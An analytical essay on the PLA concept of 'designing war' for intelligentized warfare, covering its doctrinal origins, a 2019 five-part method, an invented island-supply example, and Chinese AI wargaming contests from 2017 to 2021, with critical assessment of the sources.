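# "Designing war" (设计战争) in Chinese military thought on intelligentized warfare

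## What designing war means and how the idea arose, to 2016

"Designing war" (设计战争; as a noun, 战争设计, "war design") is an idea in the writing of officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which belong to the Chinese Communist Party. It means working out in peacetime what a future war will look like, how to fight it and what forces it will require, and then building those forces. The idea's supporters contrast this with preparing in a general way and reacting to whatever war comes.

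A campaign planner assigns tasks to existing forces against a known enemy, while a war designer works years ahead, before the make-up of the forces is settled. Wang, Bai and Yuan (2019), in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* ("Do war design well by stressing its main contents"), place planning after design. In their account, designers draw up a picture of a particular war, staffs turn it into combat plans, and the work ends in requirements for weapons, organization, personnel and the defence industry. Their article, which lays out a five-part method, appeared in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper.

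Designing a war is also separate from deciding to start one, which is up to the Party leadership. Wang and his co-authors say designers should begin with threats to national security and the wars those threats might cause. Chinese researchers seem aware that the phrase could sound aggressive. In PLA Daily's *掌握强军打赢的科学方法论* (2019), a page for China's National Day with remarks from several military researchers, Zhang Zhanqi said that Chinese soldiers love peace and oppose war before he called designing war a heavy responsibility. Such assurances do not rule out a design in which China strikes first, a possibility that one of the idea's main advocates raised in 2015.

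### Institutions, publications and forms of war

In 2013 the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institution for military theory and doctrine, published an edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book on how China should build and use its forces. The PLA's National Defense University has its own book under the same title. Neither book has the standing of the military strategic guideline. *China's New Military Strategy* (Fravel 2015) describes the guideline as authoritative guidance from the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, for all the PLA's combat-related activities. The government announces changes to the guideline in defence white papers.

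PLA theorists sort history into forms of war (战争形态), each with its own main weapons, organization and way of fighting. The sequence runs from blades and gunpowder to mechanized war, informatized war (信息化战争) and intelligentized war (智能化战争). *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, uses the Academy's 2013 book to explain how mechanized and informatized war differ. According to the book, war draws on materials, energy and information. Mechanized armies win by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatized war, information becomes decisive because it lets the services fight together efficiently and lets an attacker paralyse the enemy's command by means such as cyberattack. Intelligentized war is the expected next form, with artificial intelligence built into sensing, command and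 weapons.

That last form entered official language late. Individual officers were already using the word in 2015, when Major General Wang Kebin wrote that China's "information revolution" was passing from digital systems to networks and on to intelligentization. In October 2017 Xi Jinping called for faster development of military intelligentization in his report to the Party's Nineteenth Congress. The 2019 white paper repeated the 2015 paper's description of war as moving towards informatization, and added that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon. The National Defense University took up the theme in its 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls that book a decisive doctrinal turn, which is a strong claim to base on a university's text. The idea of designing war is older than all of these official steps, and its first advocates were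 thinking about precision weapons and networks.

Foreign analysts disagree about how much weight to give China's defence white papers. In *Highlights from China's New Defense White Paper*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called them China's most authoritative statements on national security, since the Central Military Commission, the defence ministry and the State Council all approve them. It also called them mainly a public relations tool. China Brief's *Special Issue on 2015 Defense White Paper on Military Strategy* (2015) described the 2015 paper as aimed at foreigners and ranked it below the Academy's 2013 book. A white paper can be both authoritative and written for foreigners, because approval at the top makes its contents official, while a foreign audience gives the drafters reasons to leave things out.

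Signed articles, which make up most of the writing on designing war, rank lower still. Their authors write within limits set by editors and the Party, but they do not speak for the army, and they contradict one another. Iida cites two PLA Daily articles from 2018 that disagree on whether intelligentized war continues informatized war or breaks from it. In March, two authors from the PLA's infantry college described intelligentized war as the highest form of informatized war. In July, a group from the National Defense University told readers to expect another major military revolution. A signed article is good evidence that an idea is circulating and that its author is allowed to publish it, but other evidence is needed to show that the army has adopted it.

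### Why the idea appeals to the PLA

China fought its last major war in early 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. Almost every serving officer has therefore learned the profession from exercises, books and other countries' wars. Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises, criticized the results in an article on the same page of PLA Daily as the one by Wang and colleagues. He wrote that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war, and that its organization and command were still moving from mechanization to informatization. While other armies were fighting the "classic" high-tech wars, the PLA had no war of its own to learn from and was eager for theory. It adopted foreign ideas uncritically, and Hu called some of the resulting work "garbage".

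Hu's article also suggests that many in the PLA believed it had not finished mechanizing, as the government said a month later in its 2019 white paper. *The Chinese Way of War* (Thomas 2020), a report for the US Army by an analyst at the research organization MITRE, dismisses the government's statement as "a total fabrication" in the tradition of appearing weak when strong. But Hu was telling Chinese officers much the same thing, in Chinese, to explain why new theories kept failing on the training ground, so he is unlikely to have meant it as deception.

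Designing war offers an army that has not fought recently a way to be good at war. Wu Yongliang, another of the researchers in PLA Daily's National Day feature, repeated a slogan that ranks armies without reference to combat experience: first-rate armies design war, second-rate armies cope with it, and third-rate armies trail along behind it.

The idea of designing war makes sense only if people can know a good deal about the next war before it happens, and PLA theorists have long assumed they can. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, noted in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* (2017) that the PLA studies war as "military science" and relies heavily on simulation and wargaming to develop its concepts. The PLA also has a traditional maxim that technology determines tactics. If the maxim is right, a theorist who can see which weapons are coming can work out a fair amount about how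 armies will fight with them.

Wang and colleagues state this assumption most fully. They distinguish laws of war, which concern its causes, its nature and how it changes, from laws of guiding war, which concern what to do about it. Together these make up the "winning mechanism" (制胜机理), the way the factors of a war produce victory. A designer's central job is to find this mechanism and build on it. They quote Mao Zedong, who wrote in 1938 that without forecasting, an army can only follow the war round in circles and let the war tie it up.

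Mao, however, had more than ten years of fighting to generalize from when he wrote that. His successors have to find their laws in other people's wars or in exercises, and Hu's article describes a case where this went wrong. In a brigade exercise, the attackers could not break through the defence of the blue force (the PLA's term for the side that plays the enemy). Chinese theorists, like many others, had concluded from recent wars that the way to beat an enemy was to destroy or disable the key points of his system. But soldiers of the blue force told Hu that losing their command post would not have beaten them. Units of battalion size and below did most of the resisting, and they had arranged beforehand how to work together. Hu concluded that a theory that holds for strategy and large campaigns may fail in tactics. A designer who applies a law at the wrong level will build the wrong army,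 and may not find out until it has to fight.

### Early statements, 2001 to 2013

Yao Youzhi and Zhao Dexi used the phrase in 2001, in an article on the meaning of strategy for *China Military Science*, a journal for PLA officers. According to Thomas's summary, they made the design of war depend on the national interests that the army has to protect, attention to changes in the form of war, and new concepts and ways to prepare. The new concepts included stratagems and asymmetric methods, which let a weaker side avoid meeting a stronger one head on. The order is reasonable, because interests determine what a war would be about, the form of war determines what fighting it would be like, and concepts and preparation are what the army can do about both. But the method is thin, because a staff officer could not use it to work out a force requirement from an interest.

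The PLA's guideline at the time was to prepare for local wars under high-tech conditions, meaning limited wars near China against a better-equipped opponent. Yao and Zhao treated preparing for war and preventing it as peacetime tasks, and limiting its spread as a wartime task. They also wrote that struggle short of war had become an extension of warfare. Thomas infers from this that they saw no line between war and peace. The passage can support that reading, although their division of tasks depends on a distinction between the two.

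In Thomas's account, Wu Chunqiu's 2002 article in the same journal did not use the phrase "designing war", but it made an argument that the idea depends on. Wu held that strategy combines objective reality, which follows its own laws whatever anyone wants, with subjective initiative, the ability to understand that reality and deliberately change it. Initiative alone would mean that human will decides everything, while objective reality alone would make leaders fatalists. Designing war involves both, since the designer cannot choose the laws but can choose how to use them. Wu added that when reality changes in kind, the strategist has to start again from the new situation, a condition that later enthusiasts mention less often. A war design therefore goes out of date when such a change occurs, and an army that has spent fifteen years building towards it may be slow to notice.

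According to Thomas, the Academy's own *Science of Military Strategy* said in 2013 that the PLA would actively design future warfare, rather than passively adapt to it, by grasping new trends and forecasting future struggles. It called for China to create situations rather than let an opponent decide where and when a clash would come. The book carries more weight than anything by Yao and Zhao, or by Wen Bing two years later, because the Academy put its name to it.

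### Wen Bing and the 2015 strategy

Wen Bing's article appeared on 8 July 2015 in *Study Times* (学习时报), the weekly of the Party's Central Party School. Wen was a researcher at the Academy's Research Center for National Defense Policies (Beijing Review, 2015) and had helped to draft that year's white paper, according to the state broadcaster China Radio International (CRI, 2015). Given his reported role, the article is better read as a drafter's explanation of what he and his colleagues had meant, though Thomas, who gives a detailed English account of it, calls it a "critique" of the white paper.

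The "basic point" of military preparation is the kind of war the PLA is supposed to be ready for. In 1993 this was local war under modern and especially high-tech conditions, and in 2004 it was local war under conditions of informatization. In 2015 it became "winning informationized local wars", in the words of Fravel's subtitle. Wen took the removal of the word "conditions" to mean that informatization now defined the war itself, rather than being one of the circumstances in which it would take place. In his account, the early stage of mechanization plus informatization was giving way to "smart manipulation plus all-area coverage plus long-range precision operations". "Smart manipulation" is close to what PLA authors would soon call intelligentization.

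In Thomas's account, Wen then argued that the side that gathers and combines information better takes the initiative, and that mastery of information decides the outcome. He concluded that China could no longer adapt to war and had to design it, including the course it might take, "in accordance with the mechanism for winning wars". He wrote that the PLA should enrich its methods for pitting one whole system of forces against another, and add what the translation calls "fantastic stratagems". He ended with Mao's maxim that the enemy fights in his way and we fight in ours.

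The white paper gave this some support. Wen told CRI that under the new strategy China's guidance should shift from containing crises and wars to establishing a favourable security posture. This is the same preference for shaping events over responding to them, applied to national policy. But Thomas, who goes through the white paper section by section, reports the demand to design war from Wen's article and not from the paper. As a drafter, Wen is a better guide to official thinking than most people who write signed articles, but his role does not make his wording the Central Military Commission's.

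### Does designing war mean striking first?

China's declared strategy is active defence, whose best-known rule is to strike only after the enemy has struck. Wen wrote that the PLA should combine this rule with "preemptive action to seize the initiative". Thomas sees this, and much other PLA writing over two decades, as a sign of growing reliance on the offensive side of active defence.

The combination had precedents. Chen Zhou, who in 2015 directed the centre where Wen worked, had written in 2002 that the rule did not exclude sudden first strikes within a campaign, or counterattacks into enemy territory. In 2005 a research group at the Academy advised that once armed conflict is inevitable, China should spare no effort to gain the strategic initiative, because the side that acts quickly can force a result before the other has time to react. The same group preferred negotiation to force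 while a crisis could still be contained. In these texts, the decision to attack depends heavily on who judges that a war has become inevitable, or that the enemy has already struck, and on what evidence.

Wen sounded milder in English, telling Beijing Review that the new strategy would not change the defensive nature of the PLA Navy. Such reassurance is expected in a magazine for foreign readers, so it is weaker evidence than what he wrote for Party officials. However, "preemptive" is a translator's word, and getting ahead of an opponent does not necessarily mean firing first.

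Designing war does not logically require pre-emption. Wen's case for moving early rests on the belief that, in informatized war, whoever wins the contest for information at the start is likely to keep the initiative. A designer who expected future wars to favour the side able to absorb a first blow would still be designing war, but would ask for shelters, dispersed units and deep reserves. The risk comes later, from the forces that a design produces. If the PLA builds mainly for a fast opening, its leaders may find in a crisis that nobody has prepared for waiting.

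## The method set out in PLA Daily in 2019

Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi published their article on the Military Forum page of PLA Daily on 20 June 2019. *战争设计工程技术研究* (Sha, Mao and colleagues, 2005) was an earlier attempt at a method, written for a systems-engineering journal and concerned with the technology of "war design engineering". The 2019 article was written for a wider readership of officers and used no equations or examples. It lists five "main contents" of war design: judging the form of war, forecasting the war, grasping the winning mechanism, developing a war conception and building a system of forces. The order matters because the article describes the first four as preconditions for the fifth, though it does not call them steps.

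### From the form of war to the forces

Designers begin with new technology and recent wars, and ask whether a new form of war has arrived. Wang and his co-authors look for a qualitative change in equipment, in the organization of forces and in the way they fight. The change in equipment is decisive and the other two follow from it, but a new form exists only once all three have changed. The authors thought that recent wars mixed several generations, and that war in general was moving into the advanced stage of informatized war, with growing signs of intelligentization. By their own test, intelligentized war had not arrived in 2019. Bai took the same position in October, when he and two other authors called for research on "informatized local wars" with intelligentized features.

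The test works better on the past than on the present, because the three changes do not happen at the same time. An officer in the 1920s could see that tanks were new, but armoured divisions and the methods for using them came later. Planners who wait for all three changes will be late, but if they have only the equipment to go on, they have to guess at the other two.

The forecasters use this judgement, along with the threats to national security and the state of other armies, to describe a particular war. The description covers the threat, the trigger, the opponent, the war's aims, nature, style, scale and intensity, and when and where it would happen. The forecasters are supposed to combine expert judgement with calculation, and to estimate the factors that would decide the outcome. Wang and his co-authors do not explain how to weigh a likely small war against an unlikely large one, although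 forces suited to one may be poorly suited to the other.

The form of war and the forecast are then used to find the winning mechanism, which should explain why one side would win. The article calls this mechanism the guide for the whole design, because the operational concepts, the war conception and the required capabilities all follow from it. Given how much depends on the mechanism, it is a serious omission that the article gives no procedure for finding it and no way to tell a true mechanism from a merely plausible one.

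To write the war conception, designers apply the mechanism to the forecast war, taking account of their forces' capabilities and tasks. The conception sets out the threat, the environment, the time and place, the tasks, the opponent, the style of operations, the main fighting methods and the risks. Staffs then turn it into combat plans. The conception has to reflect what the forces can do, but the last part of the method is to decide what they should be able to do. A real staff would therefore have to repeat the steps several times. Wang and his co-authors describe a single pass and do not discuss this circularity.

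The last part of the method converts the conception into measures of capability, and then converts those into requirements. The capabilities are moving forces over long distances, attack and defence in several dimensions, support from a "sky net", and nuclear deterrence. The requirements cover the army's size, structure, organization, personnel and weapons, and the defence science and industry behind it. The article warns against adding platforms and people without joining them into a working system. It also says designers should balance the army's needs against the economy's, and balance the theatre commands, which run operations, against the services, which build forces.

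They sum up the desired way of working in four phrases: requirements lead, technology supports, experiments optimize, and the whole system moves together. "Experiments optimize" (实验优化) is the article's only reference to experiments. They do not say who would run the experiments, when, or what result would require the designers to return to an earlier part.

### An invented example

The following illustration does not come from a Chinese source. An army must supply a garrison on an island 150 kilometres from its coast. The garrison needs 200 tonnes of food, fuel and ammunition a day.

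The designers see that other armies are buying cheap attack drones by the thousand, setting up units to operate them, and letting the drones in a swarm choose their own targets. Equipment, organization and fighting methods have all changed, so the designers conclude that ships will face large numbers of weapons that need no radio contact with an operator. The forecasters expect that an opponent who wants the island will try to starve out the garrison over sixty days, without attacking the mainland. The winning mechanism is that a swarm defeats a large ship by making it use up its interceptors. The supplier should therefore give the swarm many poor targets instead of one good one.

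The war conception replaces a ship carrying 2,000 tonnes every ten days with forty small uncrewed boats every night, each carrying ten tonnes. If the drones sink half the boats on the way out, 200 tonnes still arrive each night. The main risks are storms and running out of boats. Losing twenty boats a night for sixty days would use up 1,200 boats, so the army needs either a very large stock or yards that can build twenty a day. It also needs people to load and control the boats, and landing places that the enemy cannot easily close. The arithmetic is crude, but it shows how a war conception can lead to a specific shipbuilding requirement.

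Suppose the designers had decided at the start that drones would continue to depend on radio links to their operators. The winning mechanism would then be to cut those links. The conception would keep the large ship and give it two escorts with jammers, which the army would then buy. Each part follows from the one before, so a reviewer who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong. But in the war the jamming would have no effect on the drones, and the first ship they sank would take ten days of supplies with it. The army could not change its plans quickly, because it would have committed its money, crews and dockyards to the escorts.

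A wargame might not reveal the mistake either. If the programmers accept the official judgement about the form of war, the drones in their game will also need radio links, so jamming will work every time. Someone would have to build a game on the opposite assumption, and the five-part method doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

The two possible errors also differ in severity. An army that buys 1,200 boats and then meets drones it could have jammed has wasted money, but it can still feed the garrison. Designers who compared the consequences of each error could choose the boats without being sure about the drones. Wang and his co-authors ask for an accurate forecast and do not discuss how to choose forces that would still be adequate if the forecast were wrong.

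### The case for moving early

Wu Yongliang's saying that first-rate armies design war appeared in PLA Daily on 1 October 2019. Wu had moved from a field unit into research and hoped to break new ground in the study of war design. The newspaper gave no affiliations for Wu or the other speakers, or with its June article, so there is no basis for attributing the views in either piece to a particular institution. The saying is weak as history, since France carefully designed its next war between the world wars, built the Maginot Line to fit the design, and lost in six weeks.

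On the same October page, Shao Longfei and Dong Xiaowei argued that intelligentized war was only beginning, so China should not miss the chance to make the first move in designing it, though they said nothing about attacking first. They saw the first signs of this kind of war in the spread of uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, and in new fighting methods such as swarm attacks. They expected AI to take over much intelligence analysis and to produce, assess and improve combat plans. In their view, the winning mechanism was also changing, because people and weapons were merging and the faster side would have a growing advantage.

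Their argument has some merit, because an army that settles early on a way of using drones can shape its training and industry around it while its rivals are still arguing. But an army that decides early also has less evidence to go on. In 2019 the equipment was changing quickly and nobody yet knew which organization and methods would suit it, so Shao and Dong were in effect asking for a design before the form of war had passed the test in the June article.

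Repetition in the military press can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Shao and Dong name swarm attrition, multi-domain manoeuvre and "cognitive control" as the typical operations of intelligentized war. Thomas quotes almost the same list from an article You Guangrong published a year earlier. Shao and Dong may have reached the list independently, but more likely the phrases were already in circulation, so their agreement with You adds little support to the forecast.

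### Testing in peacetime

Yao Jian, who had trained as an engineer before going into military research, told PLA Daily that researchers should combine theory with technology, and develop core concepts alongside experiments that test them in operational conditions. Testing concepts during development is better than waiting until the end of the process, where Wang and his co-authors mention experiments, because a concept that fails after the army has bought the equipment wastes much more than the research time lost to an early failure.

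Zuo Dengyun made the fullest argument for such testing in a February 2019 article on AI and naval warfare, which Thomas summarizes. Zuo wanted planners to calculate in advance a war's objective, the campaign's goal, the chances of success, the risks, the casualties, and the use of supplies and ammunition. The work should start in peacetime with a search for weaknesses in the opponent's systems, followed by "algorithm experiments and confrontation exercises" against them. Zuo also wanted concepts for AI-driven operations at sea to be tested, so that the navy could later fight according to its programs and win by its algorithms. Zuo believed that superior AI could let a weak side beat a strong one that did not know about it.

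Zuo's list is more useful to a staff than anything in the five-part method because it names quantities they can calculate and later compare with an exercise. Some are harder to know than others. Engineers can estimate how much ammunition a ship uses against fifty drones, but the chance of winning a campaign depends on what the enemy decides to do, including what he does after noticing the plan. Thomas also cites Wang Chunfu, who warned in March 2019 that AI could not remove the uncertainty created by stratagems, deception and false information. Gu Jingchao and Liu Kui pointed out that an opponent who works out an algorithm's logic can lead it into mistakes. Winning "based on the algorithms" therefore requires an enemy who has not understood them, which testing at home cannot guarantee.

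### Hu Jian's objections

In an article printed beside the five-part method, Hu Jian explained why new theories so often failed in exercises. Hu blamed borrowed ideas, confusion between levels of war and a poor fit with the existing army. The article does not mention war design, but all three problems could easily ruin a war design.

An honest forecast would expose some of the theories borrowed from foreign wars. In 1991 American forces had months to assemble near Iraq before they attacked, and a Chinese designer who copied their methods would have to explain why a different opponent in a different place would allow the same buildup. It is harder to keep borrowed ideas out of the winning mechanism, because designers will probably look for that mechanism in the same wars.

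The method would do little to stop planners from applying a rule from one level of war at another. Hu argued that a target's value falls as one moves down from strategy through campaigns to tactics. Losing a national command centre may paralyse a country, but the blue-force brigade in his exercise could fight on without its command post, which mainly coordinated and sent support. Hu compared the brigade's mobile defence to a walnut shell that attackers had to break before they could reach the system inside. Wang and his co-authors look for the mechanism of a whole war and then use it to shape everything down to weapons and personnel, so a sound rule about national command systems could end up in a brigade's orders. Free-play exercises at brigade level can catch the error, as they did in Hu's case, but they have to take place before the army builds forces to suit the rule.

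The method does better on fit. Hu wanted officers to judge a theory less by its novelty than by how well it matched the army's weapons, organization and command. He wrote that foreign theories had worked because they matched the armies that produced them. Under the five-part method, designers must consider existing capabilities when they write the conception, and any gap becomes a requirement for new forces. But filling those gaps means changing the army to suit the theory, and Hu wanted theories that suited the army China already had. Changing the army is a reasonable aim for a war fifteen years away, but Hu's advice is safer if the war comes next year.

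### Comparison with American joint concepts

Much of this is ordinary practice elsewhere. In the United States, a joint concept describes a military problem the services expect to face, proposes a solution and identifies the capabilities they would need. Staffs test concepts in wargames and experiments, and those that hold up can influence doctrine, training and purchases. Thomas ends his remark that the Chinese even design war with an exclamation mark, but the US Army Futures and Concepts Center, which sponsored his report, had the job of working out how the army should fight in future.

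Wang and his co-authors begin with the historical form of war and the laws that govern it, and arrive at the military problem later. American concept writers usually begin with the military problem, such as getting forces into a region that an enemy can cover with missiles. Starting with the form of war can keep designers from preparing for the last war with slightly better equipment, but it also puts the most speculative judgement first, where an error does the most damage.

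*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a RAND study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, places operational concepts and doctrine on the lowest of three levels, below the strategic guidelines and military strategy. The top level is the Party's military guiding theory, which needs updating whenever the leader changes. The Academy of Military Science describes military theory as testable, but some test results are easier to act on than others. A staff can change a way of using drones that fails in an experiment. But if the results suggest that the leadership has misjudged the form of war, acting on them means contradicting the level above, which few officers are likely to want to do. American concepts also have powerful sponsors, but they do not have to agree with a ruling party's theory of history.

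The PLA had been developing operational concepts well before 2019. According to Burke and colleagues, it researched and experimented with integrated joint operations from 2001 to 2005, and with operations that link many forces through information networks from 2005 to 2010. Even so, the PLA had developed a fifth generation of operational manuals without formally issuing it, and a newer generation was still in preparation. Years of work on a concept evidently do not guarantee that it will become doctrine. Wang and his co-authors wrote of opening up the "last kilometre" between theory and practice, but the unissued manuals suggest that the gap was larger than this phrase implies.

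### Thomas's claim about AI

In 2020 Thomas wrote that AI was "now being used to help design warfare", and repeated the last three words for emphasis. The articles he summarizes do not support this, because none of them describes AI helping, in peacetime, to work out how a future war would go or what forces it would require.

Wen Bing called in 2015 for the PLA to design war, but did not give AI a part in designing it. Lu Zhisheng comes closest to doing so, in an October 2018 article about automatic exchanges during "operational design" and automatic planning of missions, but Lu was predicting how command would work in a future conflict. Zhang Lu and two co-authors also made a prediction, that algorithms and virtual reality would help commanders analyse situations when training for campaigns. Zuo wrote about what the navy should do, and AI appears in that article mainly as part of the operations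 being tested.

Wang Ronghui's article from April 2019 is evidence against the claim. In Thomas's own summary, humans are the "war designers and decision-makers", while AI weapons search for, identify and attack targets. The same month Yuan Yi, who probably co-wrote the five-part method, wrote with two colleagues that most tactical command authority was passing to AI and that some campaign authority would follow. They insisted that strategic command had to stay with humans. War design belongs mostly to the strategic level, although an officer who held this view could still let a program help with the calculations.

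On the same June page as the five-part method, PLA Daily printed a more suggestive piece by Yang Yaohui, which Thomas does not discuss among these articles. It describes a future "cloud brain". Like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, the cloud brain would try out moves at high speed and offer commanders ones they had not thought of. Yang was writing about combat command, but the same ability would be useful to a war designer.

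Thomas seems to have confused designing wars in which AI fights with using AI to design wars. Elsewhere in the report he writes, more carefully, that AI and related technologies "will influence the design and conduct of future war", and his sources support that. The stronger claim could still have been true in 2020, since Chinese researchers were by then testing AI players in wargames, but the articles he cites are not evidence for it.

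## Wargames and AI players as a test of designs, 2017 to 2021

Wang, Bai and Yuan wanted to use experiments to improve a war design but did not describe any. Wargaming (兵棋推演) is the obvious way to run such experiments. In a wargame, people or programs play out a conflict under set rules, by hand or on a computer. An army can replay the same conflict many times and learn from each simulated defeat.

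### How a game could test a design

To test a plan for supplying the invented island garrison, which needs 200 tonnes of supplies a day, a staff would first set the map, each side's forces, and the rules for movement, detection and combat. One team would run the supply line, and another would play the blue force and attack however it liked. They would play the war with forty small boats a night, then with one large ship and its escorts, keeping everything else the same. If the boats kept the garrison supplied in more games, the staff would study the games where the boats failed, change the plan, perhaps by adding landing places, and play again.

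One game with each plan would show very little about which is better. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, describe computer wargames in which dice affect every attack. The same attack can wipe out an enemy squad or do nothing, and players cannot replace the units they lose. Suppose the boats' true success rate is 60% and the large ship's is 50%. The staff would need nearly 400 games with each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. AI players would therefore be useful even if they played no better than officers, because they can play 800 games and teams of officers will not.

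The blue force also has to vary its plan. Yin and his co-authors point out that strategies in a wargame can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The boats might win all 400 games against an enemy who hunts them at sea but lose to one who mines the landing places.

After the games, real units would try the plan in the field against soldiers playing the enemy. If they found that loading a boat takes three hours instead of one, the staff would put the new figure into the game. Elsa Kania and Ian Burns McCaslin describe this kind of cycle in *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory* (2021), a study for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. In their account, the PLA can test the lessons of wargames in exercises and use the results of exercises to design new games.

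### Hu Xiaofeng's systems

Dean Cheng, then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, traced the history of the PLA's computer wargames in *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015). The early games had a poor reputation. Programmers and officers worked together badly, and several colleges and headquarters built their own systems, which had little in common. Cheng quotes a Chinese complaint that "leaders don't trust it" and that units did not want to use it.

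In 1997 the Central Military Commission reportedly moved Hu Xiaofeng, a systems engineer who later became a major general, to the National Defense University to lead the work. Two years later the PLA brought its scattered wargaming projects under one structure, with Hu as chief designer. His team interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. In the early 2000s it produced the "Whetstone" series for training campaign commanders. It then produced "Absolute Victory", a strategic game that included economics and politics. In 2007 Hu apparently began a system to link the campaign and strategic levels. Kania's 2019 slides, *Learning without Fighting*, date the launch of an initial system to about 2014.

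The commanders had some grounds for their distrust. According to Cheng, Chinese writers admitted that earlier games had followed a script or depended on subjective judgement. The new systems gave players more freedom, and when one game reported heavy casualties, the organizers could show the players the algorithms behind the figure. This is important for testing a design because officers who can see the calculation can dispute it, instead of ignoring the game or trusting it too much.

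Hu still thought wargames lacked a way to imitate human intelligence, meaning how commanders read a situation and decide what to do next. In a 2017 survey that Yin and colleagues summarize, he argued that this is the hardest part of wargaming. Formulas can estimate how many missiles hit a ship, but they cannot determine whether the enemy admiral turns back. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) reported that Hu was by then exploring an AI blue force. AlphaGo's victories had encouraged Chinese strategists to think that a program could find stratagems no human player would.

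### The contests of 2017 and 2018

Kania's *Learning Without Fighting*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in April 2019, is the fullest English account of the first AI players. In September 2017 the China Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, co-sponsored a forum on AI and wargaming at the National Defense University's joint operations college. A program called Prophet 1.0 (先知), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, played there without human help and beat human teams seven to one. In December it beat what the article calls top teams three to one. In April 2018 a state rocket developer, the Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, held its own contest. Its "AI commander program", Xiao Yi (小奕), beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two.

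Kania took these scores from Chinese press reports and the organizers' announcements, which omit how experienced the human players were, how long they had practised, and which side the program played. The 2017 opponents probably came from that year's national wargaming tournament, which drew several thousand participants from universities. If so, Prophet beat good student players and perhaps some cadets, but it may not have beaten any officer who had commanded a brigade.

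The sources differ on which game Prophet played. According to Kania's slides, Prophet first appeared at the 2017 tournament, where the game was *Iron Armored Assault Group*, a tactical game of land combat. *From Chess to Warfighting* (Hsieh 2021), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, instead describes Prophet as the AI built for *Mozi: Future Commander*, which covers joint operations. Kania's slides list *Future Commander* as the 2019 tournament game, so Prophet most likely played the land game in 2017 and Hsieh was describing a later version. Xiao Yi played on a platform for aerospace decisions, whose scenarios Kania does not describe.

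If the sides were equal and the games independent, which is a generous assumption, eight games could go 256 equally likely ways. The program wins at least seven games in nine of them, so it would match or better Prophet's September score by luck about 3.5% of the time. The corresponding chances are 31% for three to one and 14% for six to two, so only the September result is hard to attribute to luck. If Prophet's two contests were comparable, its combined record is ten wins and two losses, which an equal player would match or better about 2% of the time. Prophet was probably stronger than the teams it met, but the evidence that Xiao Yi was stronger is weak.

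The assumption of equal sides is doubtful, however. Yin and colleagues, who work at the institute that built Prophet, stress that wargames, unlike Go, are unbalanced. In some of their scenarios, one side has better reconnaissance while the other has more tanks and is stronger overall. If the stronger side wins 70% of games between equal players, and Prophet always had the stronger side, it would win by seven to one or better about a quarter of the time. Having the players swap sides would have made the contest fair, but Kania does not report whether they did.

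A program can also win for reasons that have little to do with war. It never forgets a unit or misreads a range table, and it may exploit a quirk in the rules that doesn't exist on a real battlefield. A thousand straight wins at *Iron Armored Assault Group* would show skill at the game, but not that the game is accurate about, for example, how far a tank crew can see. And if it was a tactical game, its results could not show how many tanks China should buy or which war they would fight.

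### What the AI players could do by 2021

The contests continued, and universities, institutes and companies entered programs that played against people and one another. By 2019 the programs had played thousands of rounds, according to Kania. That is enough to compare two plans properly, if the programs play well enough for their choices to be meaningful.

Yin and his co-authors were cautious about this in their 2021 survey. Most of the programs followed rules that programmers had drawn from the experience of human players. Some played at a professional level in particular scenarios, but they adapted badly to new ones, and the programmers' own understanding of the game limited them. Such a program is useful for repeating known tactics hundreds of times, but it is unlikely to find a new winning mechanism, which is what a war designer most wants from it.

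Programs that learn by playing themselves could in principle surpass human experts. But the published studies that Yin and his colleagues reviewed tested them in very simple settings, such as two tanks against two identical tanks. Yin's team knew of no work that had solved the problems of unequal sides and high randomness, and judged that existing algorithms were still some way from a breakthrough in wargaming.

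The institute's later program, AlphaWar, learned both from human play and by playing against itself. In 2020 it passed what its developers called a Turing test, meaning that experienced players could not tell it was a machine. Chen adds in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* (South China Morning Post) that it trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons. Playing like a human is not entirely an advantage in a blue force, because a program that has learned from Chinese players will tend to fight as they do, and testing a design against the United States requires an opponent that fights as Americans do.

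### Do the games "design" war?

Kania connects the contests with war design in the Jamestown article, where she writes that AI in wargames could give the PLA a way to study, and even seek to "design", intelligentized warfare. She also judges that the PLA was doing more of this than the United States was, and that it was "seemingly motivated" by the hope of designing future wars. Kania and McCaslin likewise write in 2021 that the PLA seeks to design the dynamics of future war and develop capabilities for it.

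Her evidence for official interest in AI wargaming is strong. The government's July 2017 AI plan called for the technology to support command decisions and "military deductions", a term that covers wargaming. The National Defense University hosted the first contest, and its leading wargame designer was working on an AI opponent. The motive is her inference, which she marks with "seemingly". None of the contests she describes led to a requirement for a weapon or a change in the size of a unit. Because the forces and rules were already settled, the contests compared players rather than the alternative forces a war designer has to compare.

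Other purposes explain the contests at least as well. Cociani (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, found the PLA using wargames to educate officers, recruit graduates, and experiment with AI and new theoretical concepts. Of these uses, only the work on concepts comes close to designing war. Hsieh reports that the company behind *Mozi* advertised it for researching new operational concepts and testing fighting methods, and claimed to have military research units among its customers. These uses are closer to what Kania has in mind than any score against students, although the claims come from the company selling the software.

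The inference remains plausible, because PLA authors such as Zuo Dengyun were asking for this kind of experiment in early 2019. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military also discusses the problem of designing forces under uncertainty in its passage on wargaming, which Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 25-55* (2025) reproduces. But almost all the evidence from 2017 to 2021 is about what the PLA wanted from wargames rather than what it did with them.

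### The problem of built-in assumptions

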